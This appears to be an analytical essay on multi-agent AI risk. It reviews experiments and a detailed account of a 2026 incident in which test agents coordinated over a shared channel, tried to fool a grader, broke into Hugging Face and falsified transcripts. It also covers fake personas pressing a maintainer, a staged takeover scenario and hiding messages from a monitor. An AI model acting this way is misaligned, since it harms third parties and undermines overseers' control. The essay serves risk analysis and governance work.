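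Huang and colleagues ran a small comparison in which they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini four requests that were ambiguous or mistaken. One user wanted to visit the remains of an ancient Greek colossus in Rhode Island. GPT-4o answered that the statue had stood on the Greek island of Rhodes, while GPT-4o mini placed it half an hour from Providence. The researchers judged that GPT-4o responded appropriately to all four requests and GPT-4o mini to one. However, they warn that even models that can handle such requests alone are prone to fail in a team, where the agent that receives a request may just divide it into tasks and pass them on.

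### Checking the prediction

Hammond and colleagues expect greater ability to reduce miscoordination but perhaps to worsen conflict and collusion. The table sets out what the experiments have found so far, including those described in earlier sections:

| Failure | Effect of greater ability | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Mixed. Newer Claude models completed more shared work, but o3 did worse than o3-mini. | Moderate: several experiments, with conflicting results |
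| Conflict | Mostly helped. Truces were more common, but the strongest models could lock others out sooner. | Moderate: many runs, but one scenario and one company's models |
| Commitment races | Unknown | None: no experiment let language models race to bind themselves |
| Price fixing | Mixed. Language models settled on high prices much faster than simple learners, but skill at undercutting can break a cartel. | Moderate: many experiments, few of which isolate ability |
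| Secret deals within a group | Mixed. Small models often accepted them, and larger models varied widely. | Weak: willingness depended heavily on wording |
| Sustained deception | Unknown | None: no experiment compared weak and strong groups under questioning |
| Spread of errors and lies | Mostly helped. Newer models were better at spotting a liar, but not always at resisting self-spreading instructions. | Moderate: the liar was a script |
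| Correlated failure | Mixed. Better models make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. | Moderate: mostly from test questions, not agents at work |

The prediction about miscoordination is only partly right. The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* had the same stated goal, could talk freely and gave up nothing by helping, so cooperation should have been easy for the stronger model. It had the skill to cooperate, but it treated its teammates as trading partners.

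Much of the fighting over the server happened because the agents mistook conflicting instructions for sabotage, so the result on conflict may contradict Hammond and colleagues' prediction less than it appears to. Skill at clearing up such misunderstandings should reduce miscoordination. Once the agents understood each other, they still had a real conflict over which language to use, and the Rust agent used its ability to get its own way, much as the prediction suggests. A harder test would give the agents goals they could not easily abandon and penalize whichever agent gives way.

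There is too little evidence on collusion to say whether the prediction is right. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that listing types of failure cannot show which rules, information or mixtures of agents are enough to produce them. For example, a model might appear prone to collusion or not depending on a detail unrelated to its ability, such as the $80 fee.

### Ability or training?

None of these comparisons can separate the effects of capability from those of training, which is a serious weakness. A newer model is usually more capable, but it has also been trained differently, which can change how willing it is to share, compete or ask for help. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether Mythos 5 made peace because it understood the other agents better, because its training had made it more considerate, or both.

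There is good evidence that a model's willingness can change while its ability stays the same. In the experiment by Zeng and Rudzicz, models that refused an openly unfair advantage, including Claude Sonnet 5, accepted the same advantage when it was described in neutral terms. The small bonus greatly changed o3's behaviour without making it more capable. Researchers could separate willingness from ability more cleanly by training one model in several ways, or by keeping its training the same and limiting how long it can reason before it acts.

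Most of the experiments also used copies of a single model, so a stronger agent had equally strong partners and rivals. Outside the laboratory, strong agents will often meet weak ones. Models of unequal strength have fixed prices together, but a fight over a server might go differently. Anthropic did not test unequal models in such a fight, but a copy of Mythos 5 that can lock out two copies of Sonnet 4.6 within minutes would have less need for a truce than one facing its equals.

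None of the experiments shows what happens with agents that are superhuman at strategy, and none compares the agents' strategic skill with that of the best people. The results count against a steady rise in risk with ability over the range tested, but they don't rule out a sharp rise beyond it. A sharp rise is possible because some skills are of little use until an agent is good enough at them. Huang and colleagues asked one GPT-4o mini agent to pass a secret number to another while a third blocked any message that seemed to contain one. In each of ten runs, the pair had ten rounds to invent a code, and they failed every time. The researchers did not try a stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show how much ability a pair would need to succeed.

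## What did the 2026 attack on Hugging Face show?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, though no person told them to. They took some private data and copied four private code repositories.

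On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the attack, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

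### From a hopeless task to a crowd

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken this way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel, 93% were among these 198.

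On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service, so it left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part if they had a harder task or more room to reason, which gave them longer to look for a way around the task.

The agents soon worked out how to obtain the flags without solving the tasks. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they were obtained. But the agents had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would reject any flag obtained this way. They spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it.

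The agents cooperated well, but they also failed in a correlated way. Agents that shared a model and a source held the same mistaken belief, and hundreds of them working together did not correct it. An agent could test the belief only by submitting its answer, which ended its run.

### A coordinator with limited control

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the first and a much larger computing budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes. The second agent then began dividing up the group's work and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the channel while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the second agent.

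Some of this work required volunteers because the experiments could end an agent's own run. Agents that were running out of budget, or thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing, ran these experiments so that the others could learn from the results. Recruiters pressured those that hesitated. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to sacrifice its run after others urged it to.

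However, the coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were organising the break-in. Stopping the coordinator at that point might have achieved little.

The group also coordinated badly at times. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Others ignored requests to pause programs that were blocking a shared queue. The agents were very good at hacking, but nothing in either account suggests they were better than people at running an organisation.

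### Why did so many join?

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents used them to get in. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one server to controlling several clusters of servers in under 13 hours.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the channel for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One agent acknowledged this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had stopped over the same worry, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission.

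The agents probably did not join the attack mainly out of deference to their peers. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason each. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in task solutions or other agents' past attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The agents wanted the same thing, and many more joined once one of them had shown that a way in worked. Their peers may have influenced them more by showing that the attack was possible and giving them an excuse than by giving them orders.

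Deference sometimes restrained the agents too. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

### How far to trust the record

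Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, which they estimate cover slightly over 90% of the activity on the channel between 7 and 13 July. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's own research systems. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say that the account notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

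More seriously, the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators also could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

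The classification of motives depends heavily on this analysis, but the number of messages and the fact of the break-in do not depend much on it, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each had their own evidence of the intrusion.

### The same agents without a channel

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In some cases this is almost true by definition, because an agent whose run has ended cannot learn the result of its final experiment, but its peers can. For other milestones, they say they would need further experiments to know how hard the work was. They also think some of the coordination may have distracted the agents, which never found a general way to fool the grader in the period studied.

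The attack itself passed from agent to agent. One asked for Hugging Face login details, a second found them and then a first way in, and a third gained control of a server. A simplified calculation shows how much this kind of sharing can add. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one before its time runs out. A lone agent makes all three one time in a million. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.07%. If they share what they find, each discovery has to be made only once, and the chance of success is

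(1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)³ ≈ 99.7%.

This exaggerates the benefit, because copies of a model tend to try the same things and fail together. But it shows how a channel can make a nearly impossible attack likely even if no agent becomes more skilled.

These agents would still have caused trouble without a way to communicate. In May, an agent in training used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file it needed. In July, two agents independently broke out of the inner layer of their test environments. Preventing the agents from communicating would also have been difficult. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the service in early July, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the tests restarting.

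A second incident that month shows what one capable agent may attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models that had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts that agents in later runs found and used. Despite this coordination across runs, most of the harmful activity came from a single Mythos 5 agent.

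### Much weaker agents with a channel

If each agent's chance of making each discovery were one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, a group of 700 agents that share everything would have practically no chance of breaking in. An even chance would require about 158,000 of these weaker agents, compared with about 157 of the stronger ones. If the weaker agents had no chance of making one of the discoveries, they could not break in however many there were.

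The real attack probably included such steps. The agents found and combined flaws unknown to OpenAI, Hugging Face and the makers of the software. Much weaker models would probably have got stuck early on.

They might still have formed a group. The first message boards, in May, required no hacking, because agents left notes where they had permission to write. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated this first step and found that listing a shared board on one line of a configuration file was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. In another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted each other much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. So agents may need little ability to form a group, even if they need a lot to break into a well-defended company.

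A group of mixed ability may be a more realistic danger than a uniformly weak one. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model accounted for nearly all the rest. One Sol agent reused another agent's method of running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a second Sol agent read private data with a login it had taken from the channel. Sol is far from weak, but copying a method usually takes less skill than discovering it, so a few strong agents could equip many weaker ones.

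Ability alone was not enough to cause the attack either. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and ran it without the usual safeguards. After the incident, the company measured how often a model would attack computer systems during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, which do not reduce its hacking ability.

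The incident therefore counts against the claim that agents need superhuman strategic ability to do serious damage together. It does not show that weak agents could have done the same damage, or how much of the damage was due to the channel and how much to the agents' skill, because there was no comparison group. A proper test would compare strong and weak agents, with and without a channel, on equal computing budgets in a sealed copy of the whole setting. OpenAI has deactivated the research model and locked it away, so for now its own researchers cannot repeat the original case.

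### A failure of the group or of the company?

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. But the attack provides weaker evidence that working in a group makes agents behave worse, and stronger evidence that it makes them more capable. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the channel unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 that found it were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, and the 90% figure describes an even smaller selection, so we can't use it to estimate how many ordinary agents would have joined.

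His second, more original lesson is that a company could correctly conclude that its model has no lasting hidden goal and still miss the danger of an attack like this one. Many arguments that a model is safe rest on evidence that it does not secretly pursue the same bad goal wherever it is used. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had no such goal. They were trying to pass a test, and in that situation hundreds of them began committing crimes at about the same time.

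Anderson also expects rogue groups to be more ambitious than the agents that form them, because agents with modest goals have less need for help. He admits that the evidence for this is mixed. The agents did seek each other out when they got stuck, but the group's goal never went much beyond passing the test.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, is much more sceptical. He first explained the "swarm" as a routine technique in which one program starts others and gives them parts of its job. On 1 September, after reading the METR account, he added a correction saying that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent programs, which had begun leaving messages for each other.

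His other objections do not depend on that mistake. He points out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, and may echo the many stories about rebellious AI in its training data. This is a good reason to doubt that agents joined the attack because their peers had, since the main evidence is that some of them wrote so, but it does not cast doubt on the finding that they shared and used stolen logins.

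Newport's main complaint is that talk of rogue AI distracts from the company that connected an unreliable system to powerful tools and left it unsupervised. Others made a similar complaint when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of "civilizations". Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts the point about responsibility but defends the metaphor as a way to explain the danger to people outside the field.

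OpenAI's own account partly supports Newport. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using such a board during the same security test, and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. If so, ordinary precautions could have contained even these highly capable agents, but OpenAI had not applied them to this test.

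## How much harm can agents do without superhuman ability?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got caught, and most share prices recovered from the Flash Crash within half an hour. Supporters of the capability view can draw a general lesson from such cases. Weaker agents cause accidents, some of them expensive, but people deal with them. The argument has three premises:

1. People notice the harm that weaker agents do while it is still limited.
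2. Once they notice, they stop the agents.
3. Once the agents have stopped, people repair the damage.

If all three hold, weaker agents cannot cause a permanent catastrophe. Only agents that could hide, resist shutdown or sabotage repairs could cause one, and doing so against a whole society would presumably take superhuman strategic ability.

This is the best argument for the capability view, because it is consistent with every accident described so far. But it assumes that people fail at these tasks only when someone opposes them, and people can also fail without an opponent.

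### Noticing in time

A harm spread thinly over many people can go unnoticed for much longer than a sudden failure such as a booking system crash, which customers complain about within minutes. Economists had to infer from price patterns which German petrol stations used pricing software before they could show that margins had risen.

People can also see a warning and misread it, as OpenAI's staff did two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The resulting delay matters most when harm spreads quickly. If the number of corrupted records doubles every three hours, a team that responds after six hours has four times as many to repair as at the start, and one that responds after two days has about 65,000 times as many.

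Harm can sometimes continue after people notice it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how one operator could run thousands of fake people online. Older networks of fake accounts repeated a single script, so detectors look for accounts that behave alike. But AI agents can each have their own slang, posting times and opinions on other subjects. They can join a community, stay for months, and adjust what they say to how people respond.

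The main mechanism is false consensus, since people judge what to believe partly by what others seem to believe. If 300 of a forum's 1,000 members support a claim and an operator adds 500 fake supporters, apparent support rises from 30% to 53% without anyone changing their mind. Schroeder and colleagues also expect harassment that drives journalists and politicians out of public life, perhaps before anyone can show that the outrage is fake. Exposing the operation could also spread distrust, which some operators would welcome, and people would accuse real users of being bots.

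None of this requires agents that are superhuman at persuasion or strategy. Schroeder and colleagues expect human operators to keep steering such swarms in the near term, so a person can supply the strategy. The agents' advantages are that they run continuously and can test far more messages than a human campaign could.

The evidence for large effects is thin. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, which language models remove. Models have changed people's deeply held beliefs in laboratory conversations, but this may not carry over to elections. A country could usually recover from the harm caused by even a successful swarm. The exception would be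 if a government used the resulting distrust to postpone elections and then stayed in power.

### Being willing to stop

A company can usually switch off agents that run on its own servers, but it may not want to. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agents make mistakes that cost $2 million a year. At first, the old booking staff still work there, and operating without the agents would cost an extra $1 million a year, so the hospital should switch them off. Ten years later, the staff have left, and operating without the agents would cost an extra $50 million a year. The hospital will probably keep the agents, even though they are no better at resisting a shutdown than before.

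Competition can keep firms using agents even when they would all be better off without them. Imagine ten shipping firms that each save $10 million a year by using agents. Each firm's agents also cause $3 million of disruption a year to each of the ten firms, including their owner. When all the firms use agents, each saves $10 million and loses $30 million. But a firm that stops alone gives up $10 million and avoids only $3 million in losses, so it ends up $7 million worse off. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma that doesn't depend on the agents' ability to plan.

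Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) extends this logic to a whole economy. In his story, companies adopt software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers soon let it direct their staff. The most automated companies make deals faster and win business from the rest. They begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, energy and robots, until together they can make everything they need without people. By the time people are sure that these companies are working against human survival, they rely on the companies for their basic needs, and production keeps using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

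No single agent controls this process. Critch calls it "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it continues no matter which agents carry it out. If one company pulls out, another takes its customers. Hammond and colleagues likewise list selection pressures among their seven risk factors.

One objection to Critch's story is that governments can restrain all the companies at once, as they do with pollution. Critch answers that people act too late, but in his story the companies' facilities are also well defended. His answer therefore relies partly on the resistance that the capability view says a catastrophe requires. The story also needs agents that can manage, negotiate, engineer and manufacture at least as well as the people they replace.

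*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why governments might not act. Governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that raised most of its money from AI-run companies would need its citizens less, much as some oil-rich states do. Strikes lose their force when machines can do the work. Companies can also spend their profits on influencing laws and culture, so people who lose economic power find it harder to defend themselves politically, even if no AI system is seeking power.

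One reply to the argument is that Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' labour will not necessarily treat them badly. Slow change would also give people time to pass laws while they still had votes. It is less clear that they would use that time, because a country that restrained its AI companies might fall behind its rivals, like the shipping firm that stops alone. The argument assumes that AI can replace people at most work, including much of the work of government, but not that it can outwit them.

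### Having something left to repair with

People also have to survive until they have repaired the damage. If a country has food for 30 days and needs 20 days to get its lorries moving without AI agents, it can recover from a failure of those agents. If years of automation have raised the recovery time to 60 days, the same failure could cause a famine, even if the agents have become no more capable or hostile.

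Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, describes such a point of no return in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In his scenario, a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to malfunction because conditions no longer resemble those they were trained on. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which then malfunction too, and frightened people make matters worse. In the earlier arithmetic, the crisis could push R above 1, so failures would keep spreading while fewer people were available to fix them.

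In Christiano's version, the failure is partly deliberate, because he expects training to produce some systems that seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. Once society can no longer recover, these systems have less to gain by cooperating, though recognising that point would take some strategic ability. A similar cascade could occur among systems that are merely brittle, but only if people had already handed over much of the work they need to survive.

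Much simpler agents could do irreversible damage if people connected them to something dangerous enough. If two enemies each had a fully automatic version of Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, a false alarm could start a nuclear exchange before anyone intervened. This is the clearest exception to the premise that recovery is possible, although the severity comes from the weapons. Keeping software away from the launch decision would remove this danger without limiting the ability or number of agents elsewhere.

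### Competent at nearly everything

Apart from the nuclear case, these routes to permanent catastrophe give little support to the idea that many weak agents are enough. Agents that could replace most workers could also replace most negotiators and planners, so they would have roughly ordinary human strategic ability. They would probably also work at superhuman speed, but they would not need to plan better than the best human strategists.

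The arguments therefore weaken the claim that catastrophe requires superhuman strategic ability, but they do not show that agents far below human level could cause one. They also depend on how much people automate. A society that kept trained staff, spare stocks and manual controls could use the same agents with much less risk. But these safeguards cost money every year, and competitors that skip them will look more efficient until something goes wrong.

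### A foothold inside an AI company

Less capable agents might also cause a catastrophe by preparing the way for stronger ones. Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, predicted in late August 2026 that leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company within six months. This means a group of agents that keeps running on the company's computers without its knowledge or control. She did not predict a takeover within six months, but described how one might follow:

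1. The agents weaken the security and monitoring systems that could expose them.
2. They recruit newer, more capable models and try to make them loyal to the group.
3. The company hands over more of its work, including the development of future models, to agents that the group controls.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which allows the group to seize power.

The first agents in this sequence do not need the abilities of the last ones. They only have to avoid discovery long enough for the company to train better models that they can recruit. Cotra points out that the agents in the July attack put little effort into deceiving human investigators because they were trying to fool an automated grader. Future groups may hide better, so people might not get such a clear warning again.

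One objection is that the July agents were trying to pass a test, and an agent that is merely trying too hard to finish a task has little reason to keep a secret group going afterwards. Cotra's forecast depends on another jump in ambition and deceptiveness like the one she saw over the previous six months. That could happen, but companies can also change how they train their models in response.

Basic precautions might prevent the first step. For example, OpenAI could have run the test on machines that couldn't connect to the internet or to each other. The final step is also vague. Controlling an AI company falls far short of controlling an army, and Cotra's account assumes that governments have become dependent in the meantime.

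The prediction will be hard to check when the six months end in February 2027, because it concerns what agents will be able to do, and if they did it successfully, nobody would know. The early steps of her forecast, in which many cooperating agents evade control, are plausible and fit the scale view. But the later steps depend on rapid gains in ability, as in the capability view.

### What 272 experts expected

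In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, including multi-agent risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

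For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

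The experts did not rate multi-agent risks among the five most severe if things carried on as usual. The gap may be small, because those five averaged only 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. With cost-effective efforts, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but gave only five of them a chance above 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among those five either, so their chance was between 5% and 10%. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 12% chance, and gave weapons and cyberattacks the same.

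These figures don't show whether people could recover. The survey counts a $100 billion loss as catastrophic even if the world economy recovers within a year. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, that worried people may be more likely to answer such surveys, and that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than good forecasters do. On the other hand, the experts answered before the incidents of 2026.

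The experts' comments are more useful for this dispute than the percentages. One wrote that multi-agent systems are "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". This expert thought proper controls on deployed AI systems could deal with coordinated cyberattacks, and better transparency could deal with agents that invent their own languages. Another feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not switch them off to find a fault. A third worried less about the first human-level system than about many such systems working together faster than people could oversee them.

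If multi-agent risks mainly make other risks worse, scoring them separately will understate their importance. Suppose cooperation between agents raises the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 8% to 12%. Experts would probably count the extra four percentage points as cyberattack risk, even though limiting cooperation could remove them.

### Rules for models or rules for groups

The two views call for different precautions. On the capability view, a company should test each new model and add safeguards once it can do certain dangerous things, such as break into well-defended computers. On the scale view, a company also needs to ask how many copies will run, what they can access and whether they can contact each other. The basic reason is that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out.

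A rule based only on tests of a single agent would treat one copy of a model the same as a million connected copies, while a rule based only on the number of agents would have missed the single Mythos 5 agent behind most of the harmful activity that AISI reported. A better rule would lower the permitted ability as the number of connected agents rose. For example, a regulator could limit the group's chance of completing a break-in, and the company could meet that limit by using a weaker model, fewer agents or fewer connections.

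Some governments have begun to consider groups of agents directly. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), published in Australia, includes tiers of governance for multi-agent deployments. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* set out a broader plan, based on a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It has five parts:

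- Identify: give agents standard IDs and keep registries of models, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they fight, collude or manipulate each other.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of the agents.
- Report: share information about incidents before they become wider failures.
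- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

Most of this makes sense on either view. Monitoring and reporting help people notice harm, and automatic containment helps them stop it. Liability may be the weakest part, at least for the worst outcomes. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than the size of the harm would justify. It is also unclear whom to hold liable. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether companies that provide computing and networks should be responsible for multi-agent risks. One suggested that these companies could at least require proof of identity for sensitive requests between services.

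The five parts do less to address dependence on agents. A hospital could identify, test and monitor all its agents and still be unable to run without them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports the expert survey, suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for problems caused by competition or the replacement of human labour, which may also need competition policy and protections for workers. A more modest remedy would be regular drills in which an organisation works without its agents.

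### Will today's lessons hold for stronger agents?

Some lessons should hold because they do not depend on what the agents are like. Whether agents are stupid or brilliant, the number of possible pairs rises quickly as a group grows, and a company that has dismissed its staff will find it hard to switch its agents off.

Lessons about behaviour are less reliable. In Anthropic's test where agents fought over a server, the newest models made peace far more often than older ones. If a few months of development can change the result that much, a test of today's agents may be a poor guide to how agents will behave in 2028. Behaviour could also get worse, if Yudkowsky is right that highly intelligent agents will find more reasons to resist correction. A highly capable agent might even recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

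Safeguards can also become less effective as agents become more capable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends IDs for agents and tools for tracking their behaviour, and Tech Policy Press's *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* proposes central reporting of incidents as well. These measures should work well on careless agents, but agents in the incidents of 2026 had already invented supporters and falsified their own transcripts. A more capable agent might steal another's ID or leave a record that looked entirely innocent.

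The safest measures do not rely on the agents' honesty. Examples include physically separate networks, strict limits on what each agent can reach, and staff who can do the work without the agents. Networks that only look separate, like those in OpenAI's test, do not offer the same protection.
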